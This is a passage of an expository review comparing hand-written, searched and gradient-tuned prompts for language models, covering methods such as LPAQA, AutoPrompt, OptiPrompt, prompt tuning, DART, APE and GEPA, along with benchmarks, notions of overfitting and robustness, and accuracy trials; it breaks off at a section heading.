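# Hand-written prompts compared with searched and tuned prompts: accuracy, robustness and overfitting

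## Prompts, templates and what is being compared

A prompt is the text that someone gives a language model along with the material it is to work on. Rewording a question often changes the model's answer, so the choice of prompt matters. A person can write the prompt, or a program can search for one by trying candidates on labelled examples and keeping whichever scores best. A third option is to replace the words with a set of numbers and tune them by gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. Researchers have compared these options since about 2020, mostly by accuracy, and their results conflict, partly because papers use "prompt", "overfitting" and "robust" to mean several different things.

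### From a film review to a label

A language model assigns probabilities to words. Some models, such as the GPT series, predict the next word from the words before it. Masked language models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, fill in a blank using the words on both sides of it, and most early studies of prompts used these. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "Dante was born in [MASK]". A masked model given this prompt computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A token is a word or a piece of one.

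To get a classifier out of this, one words the task so that the blank carries the label. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, start from the review "No reason to watch it." They use a template, which is a prompt with a slot for each new input: "[review] It was [MASK]." The model then receives "No reason to watch it. It was [MASK]." Two label words stand for the classes, "great" for positive and "terrible" for negative, and only their probabilities count:

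P(negative) = p(terrible) / (p(terrible) + p(great))

As a made-up example, suppose the model assigns 6% probability to "terrible" and 2% to "great". The probability that the review is negative is then 6/(6+2), or 0.75, because the calculation ignores the 92% assigned to all other words.

Both the review and the template affect those two numbers. If a meaningless token replaces the review, the model will still usually give one label word a higher number than the other. Such a query is called a prompt-only query, and the imbalance it reveals is called prompt bias.

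Researchers also choose the label words, and some studies give each class several and add up their probabilities. Logan, Balažević and colleagues (2021), in *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters*, call the mapping from classes to words a verbaliser, and they count the template and verbaliser together as "the prompt". In papers that follow this usage, two "different prompts" may have the same template and differ only in the verbaliser. The set-up is still used in *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026), which reuses a template from Gao and colleagues, along with the label words "great" and "terrible".

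### Manual, searched and soft prompts

A manual prompt, such as "It was [MASK].", is one that a person wrote, and it may have been tested against alternatives. Gao and colleagues designed theirs by intuition and with an eye to formats in earlier papers. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Automated Prompting*, took four to six hand-written candidates per dataset, compared them on a small sample and kept the best. Logan and colleagues point out that the well-known manual prompts they borrowed came with no account of their origin, and that someone may have tuned them on large validation sets. They also wrote one prompt per task themselves, such as "Overall my impression is [MASK]." for film reviews, and never edited it after seeing a score. A comparison against "manual prompts" can therefore mean a comparison against a first attempt or against the best of several candidates.

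A searched prompt also consists of ordinary tokens, but an algorithm picks them for their score on labelled examples. The result can be gibberish. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) show the review "a real joy." turned into "a real joy. atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally [MASK]." Recent searched prompts mostly read as normal instructions, because a language model drafts the candidates. *Modular Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes this as a shift in the field from tuned vectors to search in natural language. A program that proposes, scores and keeps prompts is called a prompt optimizer, and the prompt it starts from is the seed prompt. A person often writes the seed, so the distinction between manual and searched prompts can be unclear.

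A soft prompt is made of vectors instead of words. A model turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers, before any other processing. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) put a few extra vectors in front of the input and adjusted them by gradient descent, leaving the model unchanged. Five such vectors contain 20,480 adjustable numbers, compared with 11 billion in the model. The tuned vectors need not match any real word, so a person cannot read a soft prompt or correct it by hand. *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) still divides automatic methods into soft prompts and text found by search.

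### The three tasks behind most early studies

Sentiment classification is usually tested on SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. It contains sentences from film reviews with human judgments of their sentiment, and it became widely used as part of *GLUE* (2018), a collection of nine English language-understanding tasks. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) lists 67,349 sentences for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing. The classes are nearly balanced, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

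Natural language inference is harder to phrase as a prompt. The model receives a premise and a hypothesis and must decide whether the first implies the second. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, give the premise "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet." and the hypothesis "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq." The two sentences share nearly all their words, but the premise does not imply the hypothesis. A common template places the blank between the sentences, "[premise]? [MASK], [hypothesis]", with "Yes" and "No" as label words.

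Several datasets cover this task. RTE is small, with 2,490 training pairs and two classes. The Stanford corpus SNLI has 570,000 pairs built around image captions and was presented by Bowman, Angeli and colleagues in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). MultiNLI (MNLI) takes its premises from ten kinds of text. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) explains that a crowdworker wrote three sentences for each premise: one that must be true if the premise is (entailment), one that must be false (contradiction) and one for which neither holds (neutral). The label word for neutral is "Maybe", and with three classes, guessing gives an accuracy of about a third.

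Fact-retrieval comparisons use LAMA, a test that Petroni and colleagues built. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). The part of LAMA that prompt studies use covers 41 relations from the public database Wikidata, with at most 1,000 facts each and 34,039 in all. Every relation has one hand-written template with a blank for the object. The model gets credit when it ranks the recorded object highest for the blank, and every object must be a single token.

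LAMA came with no training data, because its purpose was to measure what a model had already absorbed. Petroni and colleagues argued that its scores are a lower bound: if one wording fails to bring out a fact, another might succeed. That argument invited others to look for better wordings. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, collected a separate set of Wikidata facts, with no overlap, on which to select prompts, and later work did the same. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, line up the prompts that came out of this for the relation "country of citizenship":

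| Kind of prompt | Source | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Petroni and colleagues | [X] is [MASK] citizen |
| Searched, from candidates such as phrases in Wikipedia | Jiang and colleagues | [X] is a citizen of [MASK] |
| Searched, token by token | Shin and colleagues | [X] m³ badminton pieces internationally representing [MASK] |
| Soft | Zhong and colleagues | [X], five tuned vectors, [MASK] |

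### Training, validation and test examples

A careful study splits its labelled examples into three sets. It uses training examples to fit the prompt, or the model's weights if those change. It uses validation examples, also called development examples, to choose which candidate to keep, and test examples only to evaluate that candidate. Shin and colleagues follow this scheme. They propose and compare replacement tokens on training batches, pick the best prompt of the whole run on the development set, and report its score on a withheld test set.

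Practice is often looser. The organisers of GLUE keep the test labels hidden, so many papers use the official validation set as their test set, as *EmbBERT* (2025) does openly. This is harmless if nothing was chosen on that set. Logan and colleagues avoid the problem by making every choice within a small sample of the training data. Lester and colleagues use the validation set both to choose which checkpoint to keep and to report results. This probably raises the tuned prompts' scores only slightly when the set is large, but a fixed manual prompt gets no such benefit.

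"K-shot" denotes a setting with K labelled examples, but papers count K differently. Gao and colleagues count per class and add a validation set of equal size, so their 16-shot experiment on a two-class task uses 32 training and 32 validation examples. Webson and Pavlick count all the training examples together, so their 16-shot training uses 16.

With 32 validation examples, a single answer changes the score by about 3 percentage points. If a prompt's true accuracy is 90%, its score will typically differ from that by about 5 points by chance. On the 872 development sentences of SST-2, the typical chance difference is about 1 point.

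### Three things called overfitting

The most familiar form of overfitting is overfitting to the sampled examples. A search that scores many candidates on 32 examples is likely to pick a prompt that happens to suit those 32. Gao and colleagues warn of this when they introduce their own search. The prompt then scores higher on the examples used to select it than on new ones, a difference called the generalization gap. Testing the prompt on new examples from the same source reveals this gap.

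Testing on new examples does not reveal overfitting to a dataset's answer distribution if those examples share that distribution. Jiang and colleagues noticed that more than half of LAMA's answers for the relation "native language" are "French". A prompt that makes the model more likely to answer "French" for any subject improves accuracy on both the training and test facts, because both have the same skew, so there may be no generalization gap. Always guessing the most common object for each relation scores 22.0% on LAMA. Jiang and colleagues therefore also report accuracy averaged over distinct answers, so that "French" counts once however often it occurs. The same guessing strategy scores 2.2% on this measure. Shin and colleagues instead barred the answers in the training facts from appearing in their searched prompts.

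A prompt can also overfit to the metric, meaning that it raises the score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Petroni and colleagues print a LAMA query about the political party of Gordon Scholes. The recorded answer is "Labor", and the larger BERT model's first choice was "Labour", which counts as an error. A prompt that favoured the recorded spelling would score higher without making the answer any more accurate. Testing on new data with the same metric would not reveal this.

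### Three things called robustness

Robustness to prompt edits concerns small changes of wording, such as replacing a question mark with a full stop, replacing a word with a synonym, or moving the blank to the end. It applies only to text prompts, because a soft prompt has no wording to edit.

Robustness to new data concerns how well a prompt works on inputs unlike those used to choose it. MultiNLI (MNLI) allows a test of this because only five of its ten kinds of text come with training examples. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017) describes two test sets, a matched one from the same sources as the training data and a mismatched one from the other sources. Papers that report two MNLI figures are usually reporting results on these two sets.

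Robustness also includes whether a prompt still works on a new model. Shin and colleagues remark that a phrasing that works for one model may not work for every other, though a text prompt can at least be tried on another model. The soft prompts in the 11-billion-parameter model above are vectors of 4,096 numbers, while the smaller BERT model takes vectors of 768, so BERT cannot use them without some conversion.

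A prompt can do well on one of these kinds of robustness and badly on another, and authors do not always specify which they mean. Zhou and colleagues use "robustness" in another sense, to mean accuracy that holds steady as the number of labelled examples changes.

### Frozen and updated models

The most persistent difficulty in this literature is that some studies change only the prompt and others change the model as well. A frozen model keeps its weights, the numbers that training has set, while someone chooses the prompt. In prompt-based fine-tuning, researchers wrap the labelled examples in a template and then train the weights on them. The survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021) sorts the whole field by which of the two gets tuned, and the main studies fall on both sides:

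| Study | Prompts | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Petroni and colleagues | Manual | Frozen |
| Shin and colleagues | Manual, searched | Frozen |
| Lester and colleagues | Soft | Frozen |
| Gao and colleagues | Manual, searched | Updated |
| Zhou and colleagues | Manual, searched, soft | Updated |
| Webson and Pavlick | Manual | Updated, except with GPT-3 and in tests without examples |

A study that freezes the model may report a large advantage for searched prompts while a study that updates the weights reports none, and both may be right. Training on even a few dozen examples can teach the model which word belongs in the blank, after which the surrounding text matters less. Logan and colleagues make a strong version of this claim, that the prompt is extremely important only for models without fine-tuning. If a study tunes the weights for one method but not for its rival, a gap between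 them may have little to do with the prompts, even if the paper's title suggests that it does.

Whether a model's weights are frozen affects how widely a result applies. Shin and colleagues designed their search for frozen models, whereas Zhou and colleagues tested it while also training the weights, so the later trial cannot overturn the earlier result for frozen models. Methods that freeze the model can still learn from the labels. Tuning a soft prompt fits thousands of numbers to the training examples, and even a search over words carries some information from the labels into the prompt. The studies with frozen models are more relevant to people who can use a model only through a company's service and cannot change its weights.

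## How prompts are searched for and tuned

Searched prompts and soft prompts both come out of an optimization problem. A person supplies a small labelled dataset D and a loss L, a number that grows as an answer gets worse. A program then looks for the prompt with the lowest average loss:

p* = argmin over p of (1/|D|) × Σ L(f(p, x), y)

The sum runs over the examples in D. Each example has an input x and a correct answer y, and f(p, x) is the model's output for x under prompt p.

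The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. Many methods instead use the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. Suppose a model assigns 20% to the correct word and 50% to a wrong one. If a rewording raises the correct word to 40% but the wrong word is still more likely, the error rate does not change, while the log loss falls from 1.61 to 0.92. The log loss therefore reflects small improvements, and it changes smoothly enough for gradient descent to use.

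Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, state the same problem as maximizing a reward, which is 1 for each correct response. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, add a limit of B on the number of times the program may run the system. They also define the goal as the expected score over all possible inputs for the task, which an average over a small D only estimates.

BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so there are more than 10²² possible five-token prompts, far too many to test them all. Search methods differ mainly in how they choose the few they test.

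### Collecting phrasings that already exist

Jiang and colleagues searched only phrases that people or a translation program had produced. Later papers call their method LPAQA, after the archive of prompts the group released. The method handles each LAMA relation separately.

The program begins by mining Wikipedia for sentences that contain both the subject and the object of a known fact, and keeps the words between them. "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" yields "[X] was born in [Y]". This does not work for "The capital of France is Paris", because the word "capital" comes before both names. For such sentences the program analyses the grammar and keeps the phrase that links the names, "capital of [X] is [Y]". Jiang and colleagues kept the 40 most frequent phrases per relation, after discarding any that were longer than ten words or contained only punctuation and function words.

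They also generated paraphrases by translating a prompt into German and back. Seven German versions, each with seven English back-translations, give 49 candidates. The program ranks these by the probability of the round trip. The starting prompt could be the manual one from LAMA or the best mined one.

To score a candidate, the program counts how many training facts the model completes correctly with it. There were about 950 training facts per relation. One can then keep the best prompt alone, or combine several into an ensemble by averaging the log probabilities they give each answer. Jiang and colleagues print BERT's log probabilities for three prompts about who made the software DirectX, and these are enough to work an ensemble out by hand (values closer to zero are more probable):

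| Prompt | Microsoft (correct) | Intel |
|---|---|---|
| Manual: DirectX is developed by [Y] | −2.21 | −1.06 |
| Mined: [Y] released the DirectX | −1.77 | below −3.19 |
| Paraphrased: DirectX is created by [Y] | −2.23 | −2.30 |
| Average | −2.07 | below −2.18 |

The manual prompt alone gives the wrong answer, and the average of all three gives the right one. Averaging log probabilities greatly lowers the score of any answer that even one prompt makes very improbable, which is why Intel is not chosen here. A refined version of the ensemble learns a separate weight for each prompt. With 40 prompts for each of 41 relations, that makes 1,640 weights. Neither version changes the model's own parameters.

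### Swapping one token at a time

LPAQA can only find phrases that someone has already written or that a translator would produce. AutoPrompt, from Shin and colleagues, instead searches over every token in the vocabulary. A person decides only where to put the input, the blank and a few "trigger tokens". For fact retrieval, the subject comes first, followed by five or seven trigger tokens and then the blank. All the trigger tokens start as [MASK], so the search begins without any wording.

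Each step tries to improve one trigger position:

1. The program runs the model on a batch of training examples and computes the gradient of the correct answer's log probability with respect to the vector at that position. The gradient shows in which direction to move the vector to make the correct answers more probable.
2. It multiplies this gradient with the vector of every token in the vocabulary (a dot product) and shortlists the tokens with the highest results, between 10 and 100 of them.
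3. It puts each shortlisted token into the prompt in turn and reruns the model on a separate batch.
4. It keeps the token that gave the correct answers the highest probability, and the next step starts from the updated prompt.

In a toy version of the shortlisting, vectors have two numbers instead of 768 and the gradient is (2, −1). A token with the vector (0.5, 0.1) scores 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.9, while one with (−0.2, 0.3) scores −0.7. The full estimate of the gain from a swap is the gradient times the difference between the new vector and the old one, but the old vector contributes the same amount for every candidate, so leaving it out does not change the ranking.

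The rerun is necessary because a gradient is accurate only for small changes, and replacing one token with another is a large change. The gradient narrows the vocabulary to a list short enough to test by rerunning.

A search can also find label words. Shin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the class from the model's internal vector at the blank. They applied this classifier to the vector of each vocabulary word and took the highest-scoring words for each class. For one sentiment prompt, the positive words were "partnership", "extraordinary" and the word fragment "bla", and the negative words were "worse", "persisted" and "unconstitutional".

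The token-by-token search produced the citizenship prompt shown earlier, "[X] m³ badminton pieces internationally representing [MASK]". The last two words suit an athlete who plays for a country, and "badminton" is plausibly related, but "m³" and "pieces" have no evident purpose. The prompt for the position someone plays on a team, "[X] ediatric striker ice baseman defensive [MASK]", is also ungrammatical, but it contains many sports terms. The search objective does not reward grammar, so the prompts need not be grammatical.

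Shin and colleagues acknowledge that their search is brittle because it is greedy, taking the best immediate swap without looking ahead. They also note that when one class dominates the training data, the prompt it finds often just makes that class more probable. The search is also slow. For SST-2, they tried 24 combinations of trigger-token count, shortlist size and label-word count, which took two days on eight graphics cards.

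### Tuning vectors instead of words

Zhong and colleagues regarded the restriction to real tokens as artificial. If the gradient shows which way a vector should move, one can simply move it, without jumping to the nearest available word. Their method, OptiPrompt, puts vectors v₁ to v_m into the template and minimizes the average log loss over the training facts for a relation r:

L_r = −(1/|D_r|) × Σ log P([MASK] = o | t_r(s))

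D_r contains the pairs of subject s and object o, and t_r(s) is the template with the subject filled in. For "Dante" and "Florence", the term in the sum is the log probability of "Florence" in the blank that follows "Dante" and the tuned vectors. Each step moves every vector slightly against the gradient, v ← v − η ∂L_r/∂v, where η is the step size. The model's weights do not change. Five vectors of 768 numbers make 3,840 adjustable numbers per relation, fitted on 800 facts with another 200 for validation.

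Gradient descent needs a starting point, and Zhong and colleagues compared two for soft prompts. One filled the vectors with random numbers. The other took LAMA's manual prompt, "[X] is [MASK] citizen", and started from the model's own vectors for "is" and "citizen". The manual prompt also set the number of vectors and their positions relative to the blank. Starting from the manual prompt worked slightly better. The loss has many local minima, and descent from a sensible phrase seems more likely to reach a good one. Manual and soft prompts are therefore less separate than their names suggest, since the best soft prompts in that study were tuned from manual ones.

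Lester and colleagues applied the idea to classification and question answering and called it prompt tuning. Their model, T5, generates text instead of filling a single blank, so the loss covers the whole correct output. The default prompt had 100 vectors, and tuning ran for 30,000 steps with 32 examples each. They compared three starting points: random numbers, the vectors of common words, and the vectors of the class names, with common words filling the remaining places. Class names worked best in smaller models. In the 11-billion-parameter version, the starting point made no difference, and even a prompt of one vector did well.

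Before freezing T5, Lester and colleagues trained it for up to 100,000 more steps on continuing normal text, and they used that one frozen model for every task. T5 had originally learned by filling in gaps marked with special symbols, so it had never produced ordinary running text, and a few tuned vectors could not easily correct for this. Without the extra training, several mid-sized versions never output a valid class name on many tasks and scored zero.

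"The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning" looked up the real words closest to each tuned vector to see whether people could read the prompt. The words closest to a vector were often similar in meaning, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", and class names used to start the tuning tended to remain among them. Read in order, the words made no sense. At most they hinted at a subject. For example, "science" and "engineering" turned up often in prompts tuned on a set of yes-or-no questions, about a fifth of which were on nature and science.

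DART, short for "differentiable prompt", tunes the label words as well as the template. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Prompt Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, replace both with unused entries in the model's vocabulary and tune the vectors of those entries. One reason to tune the label words is that some classes, such as "country_of_birth", have no good one-word name. That class comes from relation extraction, where the task is to say how two names in a sentence are connected. On one relation extraction dataset with 16 examples per class, keeping the label words fixed lowered the score by 4.7 points, while keeping the template fixed lowered it by only 0.9.

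DART's loss is L = L_C + λL_F, where λ sets the balance between the two terms. L_C measures how well the model classifies. For L_F, the program hides a random word of the input, supplies the correct label and measures how well the model restores the word. L_F is meant to keep the tuned vectors together forming a context the model can interpret.

DART is a form of prompt-based fine-tuning that starts from a manual prompt. For film reviews, that prompt is "It was [MASK]." with "great" and "terrible" as the label words. Training updates all of the model's weights, as the paper's appendix states, although the introduction describes tuning only "a few parameters". After training on a set of product reviews, the closest real words to the two label vectors were still "great" and "terrible". Zhou and colleagues kept this design when they tested DART against manual prompts, so their trial measures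 whether further tuning improves a manual prompt. It does not show how DART would perform without one.

### Language models as prompt writers

All the methods described so far need gradients, except LPAQA, which needs the probabilities of individual words. A person who uses a model through a company's service often gets only text back. Newer methods work within this limit by having a language model write the candidate prompts.

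The basic search loop comes from Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), a 2022 method. As *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) describes it, APE shows a language model some solved examples and asks for an instruction that would produce those answers. It repeats this to get many instructions, scores each on labelled data and keeps the best. The examples do not appear in the final prompt unless the model copies them into the instruction. APE can also run further rounds that vary the best candidates, but its developers found that this stopped helping after a few rounds and left it off by default.

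Nearly all the work in this loop is scoring candidate prompts. Chen's version draws one candidate at a time and counts one run for writing it and one for each example it is scored on, so *I* candidates scored on *n* examples take *I* × (*n* + 1) runs. Chen used 20 candidates and 50 examples on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Writing the prompts took 20 of the 1,020 runs, and scoring them took the other 1,000.

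APE does not tell the model that writes its prompts why a candidate failed. In ProTeGi (2023) and TextGrad, a language model reads the failed attempts and describes what went wrong, and this criticism guides a rewrite of the prompt. Both names allude to gradients because the criticism indicates a direction for change, though neither method computes a derivative. In a system with several steps, TextGrad passes criticism of the final answer back to the earlier steps. According to Agrawal and colleagues, ProTeGi revises prompts from a small pool of the best so far, while TextGrad always revises the single best one.

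MIPROv2 (2024) searches over instructions and worked examples together. It is made for systems of several modules, each a model call with its own prompt. For each module, it first builds a list of candidate instructions, written by a language model, and a list of candidate sets of worked examples. To get the examples, it runs the system on training inputs and saves transcripts of successful attempts. At the heaviest setting, each list has 18 entries.

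One module then has 18 × 18 = 324 possible prompts, and a system with two modules has 324², or about 105,000. MIPROv2 cannot score them all, so it uses Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of which choices tend to do well. It scores some combinations and then, roughly speaking, favours the menu entries that are more common in the high-scoring trials than in the rest. Each new score updates these preferences. The statistical model only mixes existing entries, so it cannot produce an instruction that was never on the menu.

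Reinforcement learning can also improve the model that writes prompts. Gao, Wang and colleagues have this model write 16 candidate prompts, and a second, frozen model answers questions under each one. They then adjust the first model's weights to make prompts with above-average scores more likely. Averaging over many questions weakened the signal, because a prompt that helps with one question may hurt with another, which leaves the candidates with similar scores. They therefore keep only the questions on which the candidates' scores differ most, two by default.

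### One iteration of GEPA

Agrawal and colleagues' method, GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), combines written feedback with an unusual rule for choosing which prompt to revise. In a privacy task used to test it, a trusted model rewrites a user's request so that it reveals nothing personal, a stronger outside model answers the rewritten request, and the trusted model turns that answer into a reply. The score combines the reply's quality with the amount of private information that reached the outside model. The seed prompt for the rewriting module was two sentences long.

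Suppose GEPA has been running for a while and has three versions of that prompt. With invented scores on four validation requests, the pool might look like this:

| Prompt | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (seed) | 0.5 | **0.9** | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| B | **0.9** | 0.6 | **0.8** | **0.7** | 0.75 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | **0.8** | 0.5 | 0.60 |

**Choosing a parent.** GEPA marks the best score for each request (in bold). It then removes any prompt if another scores at least as well on every request and better on at least one. C is removed because B scores at least as well on every request. A has the same average as C but stays, because no other prompt scores as well on request 2. The remaining prompts form the Pareto front. GEPA picks one at random, with chances proportional to the number of requests on which it leads, so B has a 3 in 4 chance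 and A has a 1 in 4 chance. In this example, it picks A.

GEPA runs the system with prompt A on three training requests and saves the transcripts. In one request, the user wants a payment reminder for a named dentist. The rewritten request leaves out the address but keeps the name, and the feedback records a good reply and one leak. The three scores are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, an average of 0.60.

**Reflecting.** A language model receives prompt A, the transcripts, the scores and the feedback. It has standing instructions to work out what the task requires, record any specialised facts the system might need later, and include strategies that worked. It writes a new prompt, D, which adds an instruction to replace names of people and businesses with roles such as "a client" while keeping the purpose of the message.

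**Testing.** GEPA reruns the same three requests with D and gets scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. The average has gone up, so GEPA adds D to the pool and scores it on the four validation requests. If the average had not improved, GEPA would have discarded D and skipped those four runs.

Suppose D scores 0.8, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 on the four requests. It equals or beats A on every request, so A drops off the front. B leads on requests 1 and 3 and D on requests 2 and 4, so each is equally likely to be revised next. A program that always revised the best prompt would have revised B and never found D. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest validation average.

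This iteration took ten runs of the system and one call to the reflecting model. The real privacy task has 111 validation requests, so an accepted prompt takes 3 + 3 + 111 = 117 runs and a rejected one takes six. The budget of 2,426 runs therefore allows at most about twenty accepted revisions. GEPA can also merge two lines of prompts when each has improved a different module of the same system.

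The prompts Agrawal and colleagues publish from this task grow from two sentences to several pages. Much of the added text is general advice about names, dates and places, but some is more specific. One version recommends "an interdisciplinary health minor" in place of a particular course code. A later version gives a person's full name as an example of something to remove, apparently taken from a training request. The prompt goes only to the trusted model, so its text is not exposed to the outside model. Still, anyone who optimizes a prompt on private data should check whether any of that data has ended up in it.

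### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the model | Labelled examples in the main experiments | Readable result? | Starting wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPAQA | Word probabilities | About 950 per relation | Yes | Wikipedia phrases or a manual prompt |
| AutoPrompt | Gradients | Up to 1,000 per relation for facts | Real tokens, seldom a sentence | None |
| OptiPrompt | Gradients | 1,000 per relation | No | None, or a manual prompt |
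| Prompt tuning | Gradients | A full training set | No | Class names by default |
| DART | Gradients and changeable weights | Mostly 8 to 32 per class | No | An existing text prompt |
| APE's loop, in Chen's version | Text only | 15 to 50 to score each candidate | Yes | None in the prompt itself |
| MIPROv2 and GEPA | Text only | 90 to 450 | Yes | A short seed prompt |

ProTeGi and TextGrad belong with the last group, since they too need only text and revise a readable prompt.

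The number of model calls is harder to compare because calls can involve very different amounts of work. Scoring 40 LPAQA candidates on 950 facts takes 38,000 queries, but the small model predicts only one word for each. Prompt tuning at Lester and colleagues' settings processes 960,000 examples and computes a gradient for each. GEPA's budgets ranged from 1,839 to 7,051 runs, and MIPROv2's were similar. Each run covers the whole system, which has four language-model modules for HoVer, a fact-checking task, so 7,051 runs there mean about 28,000 calls. The cost is still modest. On GPT-4.1 mini, a small commercial model, Chen measured an average of about $11 per task for either GEPA or MIPROv2, including the final test.

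Little of the seed prompt's wording remains after a GEPA run. For HotpotQA, the seed was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query", which only describes the inputs and outputs. The final prompt gives detailed instructions for finding missing information and includes sample queries. People influence the result more by dividing the system into modules, writing the instructions for the reflecting model and deciding what the feedback contains. A well-written feedback function reports to GEPA which documents a search missed or which rule an answer broke, knowledge that a prompt author would otherwise have put directly into the prompt.

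### Which methods are still in use

LPAQA, AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt are now mostly of historical interest because they were built and tested on masked models that fill in one blank, while most current systems write long answers. DART dates from the same period, when researchers fine-tuned small models on a few examples per class. Prompt tuning is still possible for anyone who has a model's weights, but not with models that companies offer only as a service.

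In the methods in current use, a language model writes the prompts. MIPROv2 is part of DSPy, a widely used framework for building systems out of several model calls, and of Meta's toolkit for adapting prompts to its Llama models. Gao, Wang and colleagues compare their method with GEPA, and Chen tests both GEPA and MIPROv2. Chen also runs APE's older, plain loop as a control. Every method in this group proposes prompts and keeps the ones that score well, so an elaborate optimizer's gains may come from the number of candidates it tried. Running the plain loop on the same task shows how much the reflection, the statistical model or the reinforcement learning adds.

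## Head-to-head trials of accuracy

An accuracy trial tests several prompts on the same questions and counts the correct answers. The result depends on how much work went into the manual prompt, how much data and computing power each method could use, and how many test questions there were. Few trials treat both methods equally in all these respects. Manual prompts mostly scored higher in early trials, which used masked language models with a few hundred million parameters, but optimized prompts scored higher in many recent ones.

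### Trials on small masked models

Zhou and colleagues compared a manual prompt, AutoPrompt, DART and fine-tuning without a prompt on RoBERTa-large, a model with 354 million parameters. They updated the model's weights in all four cases. The six datasets were SST-2, the two versions of MNLI, QNLI (deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question), a set of spam emails, and a set of tweets labelled as hateful, offensive or neither. They used 8, 16, 100 or 1,000 examples per class and ran each experiment five times.

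That makes 24 combinations of dataset and sample size. The manual prompt had the highest score in 13 of them, DART in 8, plain fine-tuning in 3 and AutoPrompt in none. Counting wins hides their size, though. Averaging the published scores over the six datasets gives a closer contest:

| Examples per class | Manual | DART | AutoPrompt | Fine-tuning, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 56.3 | 58.4 | 42.8 | 40.3 |
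| 16 | 69.6 | 65.6 | 52.8 | 51.7 |
| 100 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 63.6 | 74.5 |
| 1,000 | 85.8 | 84.0 | 81.5 | 85.2 |

(The averages mix accuracy with F1, a score for the spam and tweet tasks that penalizes both false alarms and missed cases, so only the differences within a row mean much.)

AutoPrompt was clearly the least accurate method. On matched MNLI with 100 examples per class, it scored 42.3%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing, while the manual prompt scored 74.1%. In 15 of the 24 combinations, it did worse than fine-tuning with no prompt.

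AutoPrompt's label words probably explain much of this. It had to find them using the same few examples, and for that MNLI run it chose "filmmakers" for entailment, "combat" for neutral and "absence" for contradiction. The model then had to learn from 300 examples what these words stood for, whereas "Yes", "Maybe" and "No" already had roughly the right meaning. The choices improved with more data. For SST-2, AutoPrompt picked "worthless" and the fragment "Kom" at 16 examples per class, and "worse" and "Excellent" at 1,000.

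In their summary, Zhou and colleagues see a clear advantage for automated prompts only on the tweets at 100 examples per class, where DART scored 59.7 and the manual prompt 47.0. But DART also did much better on SST-2 with 8 examples per class, scoring 88.0% to the manual prompt's 77.6%. That gap is more than twice the standard deviation of either method's five runs.

Zhou and colleagues also seem to have chosen their manual prompts using the same scores they reported, which would favour those prompts. They compared hand-written candidates at 16 examples per class, and the winners' scores reappear unchanged in the main results. On QNLI, the six candidates ranged from 50.0% to 74.1% and averaged 64.1%. DART scored 59.5%, so a manual prompt picked at random would have led by about 5 points on average, not 15. On mismatched MNLI, the chosen prompt scored 60.2% against DART's 59.4%, but the average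 candidate scored 56.4%. The manual prompts' average lead is largest at 16 examples per class, which fits this explanation.

DART started from the chosen manual prompts, so it also benefited from the selection. Its extra tuning lowered the score in 15 of the 24 combinations, raised it in 8 and left one unchanged. The test sets were large, from 4,907 to 33,674 examples, so few of these differences come from chance in which examples were tested. Variation between training runs is a bigger concern. On the tweets, with 8 examples per class, the manual prompt's score had a standard deviation of 16.5 points over five runs.

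### Borrowed prompts and first attempts

Experiments by Logan and colleagues show more clearly how much the choice of manual prompt matters. For each task, they tested one manual prompt from earlier papers and one they wrote themselves and never edited. They trained RoBERTa-large and a second masked model, ALBERT, on 16 examples per class from eight datasets, with ten random seeds. For each dataset, they counted a win for the method that significantly beat the most others.

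The borrowed prompts did best on average for both models. The unedited prompts were noticeably worse, and on RoBERTa they did best on fewer datasets than soft prompts tuned from random vectors. A paper that tested only the unedited prompts could therefore have reported that soft prompts beat manual ones, the opposite of the result with the borrowed prompts.

Logan and colleagues then froze RoBERTa and let AutoPrompt and prompt tuning change only the prompt. Both scored lower than the manual prompts on average, and increasing the number of tuned vectors to 20 did not close the gap. The manual prompts appear to have included solved training examples, which would have given them an extra advantage. The automated methods also had only 16 examples per class, whereas their earlier successes came from much larger training sets and, for prompt tuning, much larger models.

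Training the weights had a far greater effect than any choice of prompt. On CommitmentBank (CB), a small inference dataset, the frozen model with a manual prompt had an F1 of 51.2, and training all the weights raised this to 90.6. Removing the prompt's wording, so that the model saw only the two sentences and a blank, gave 91.2. On SST-2 the wording still helped, raising accuracy from 83.8% to 92.6%.

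### How many examples a manual prompt is worth

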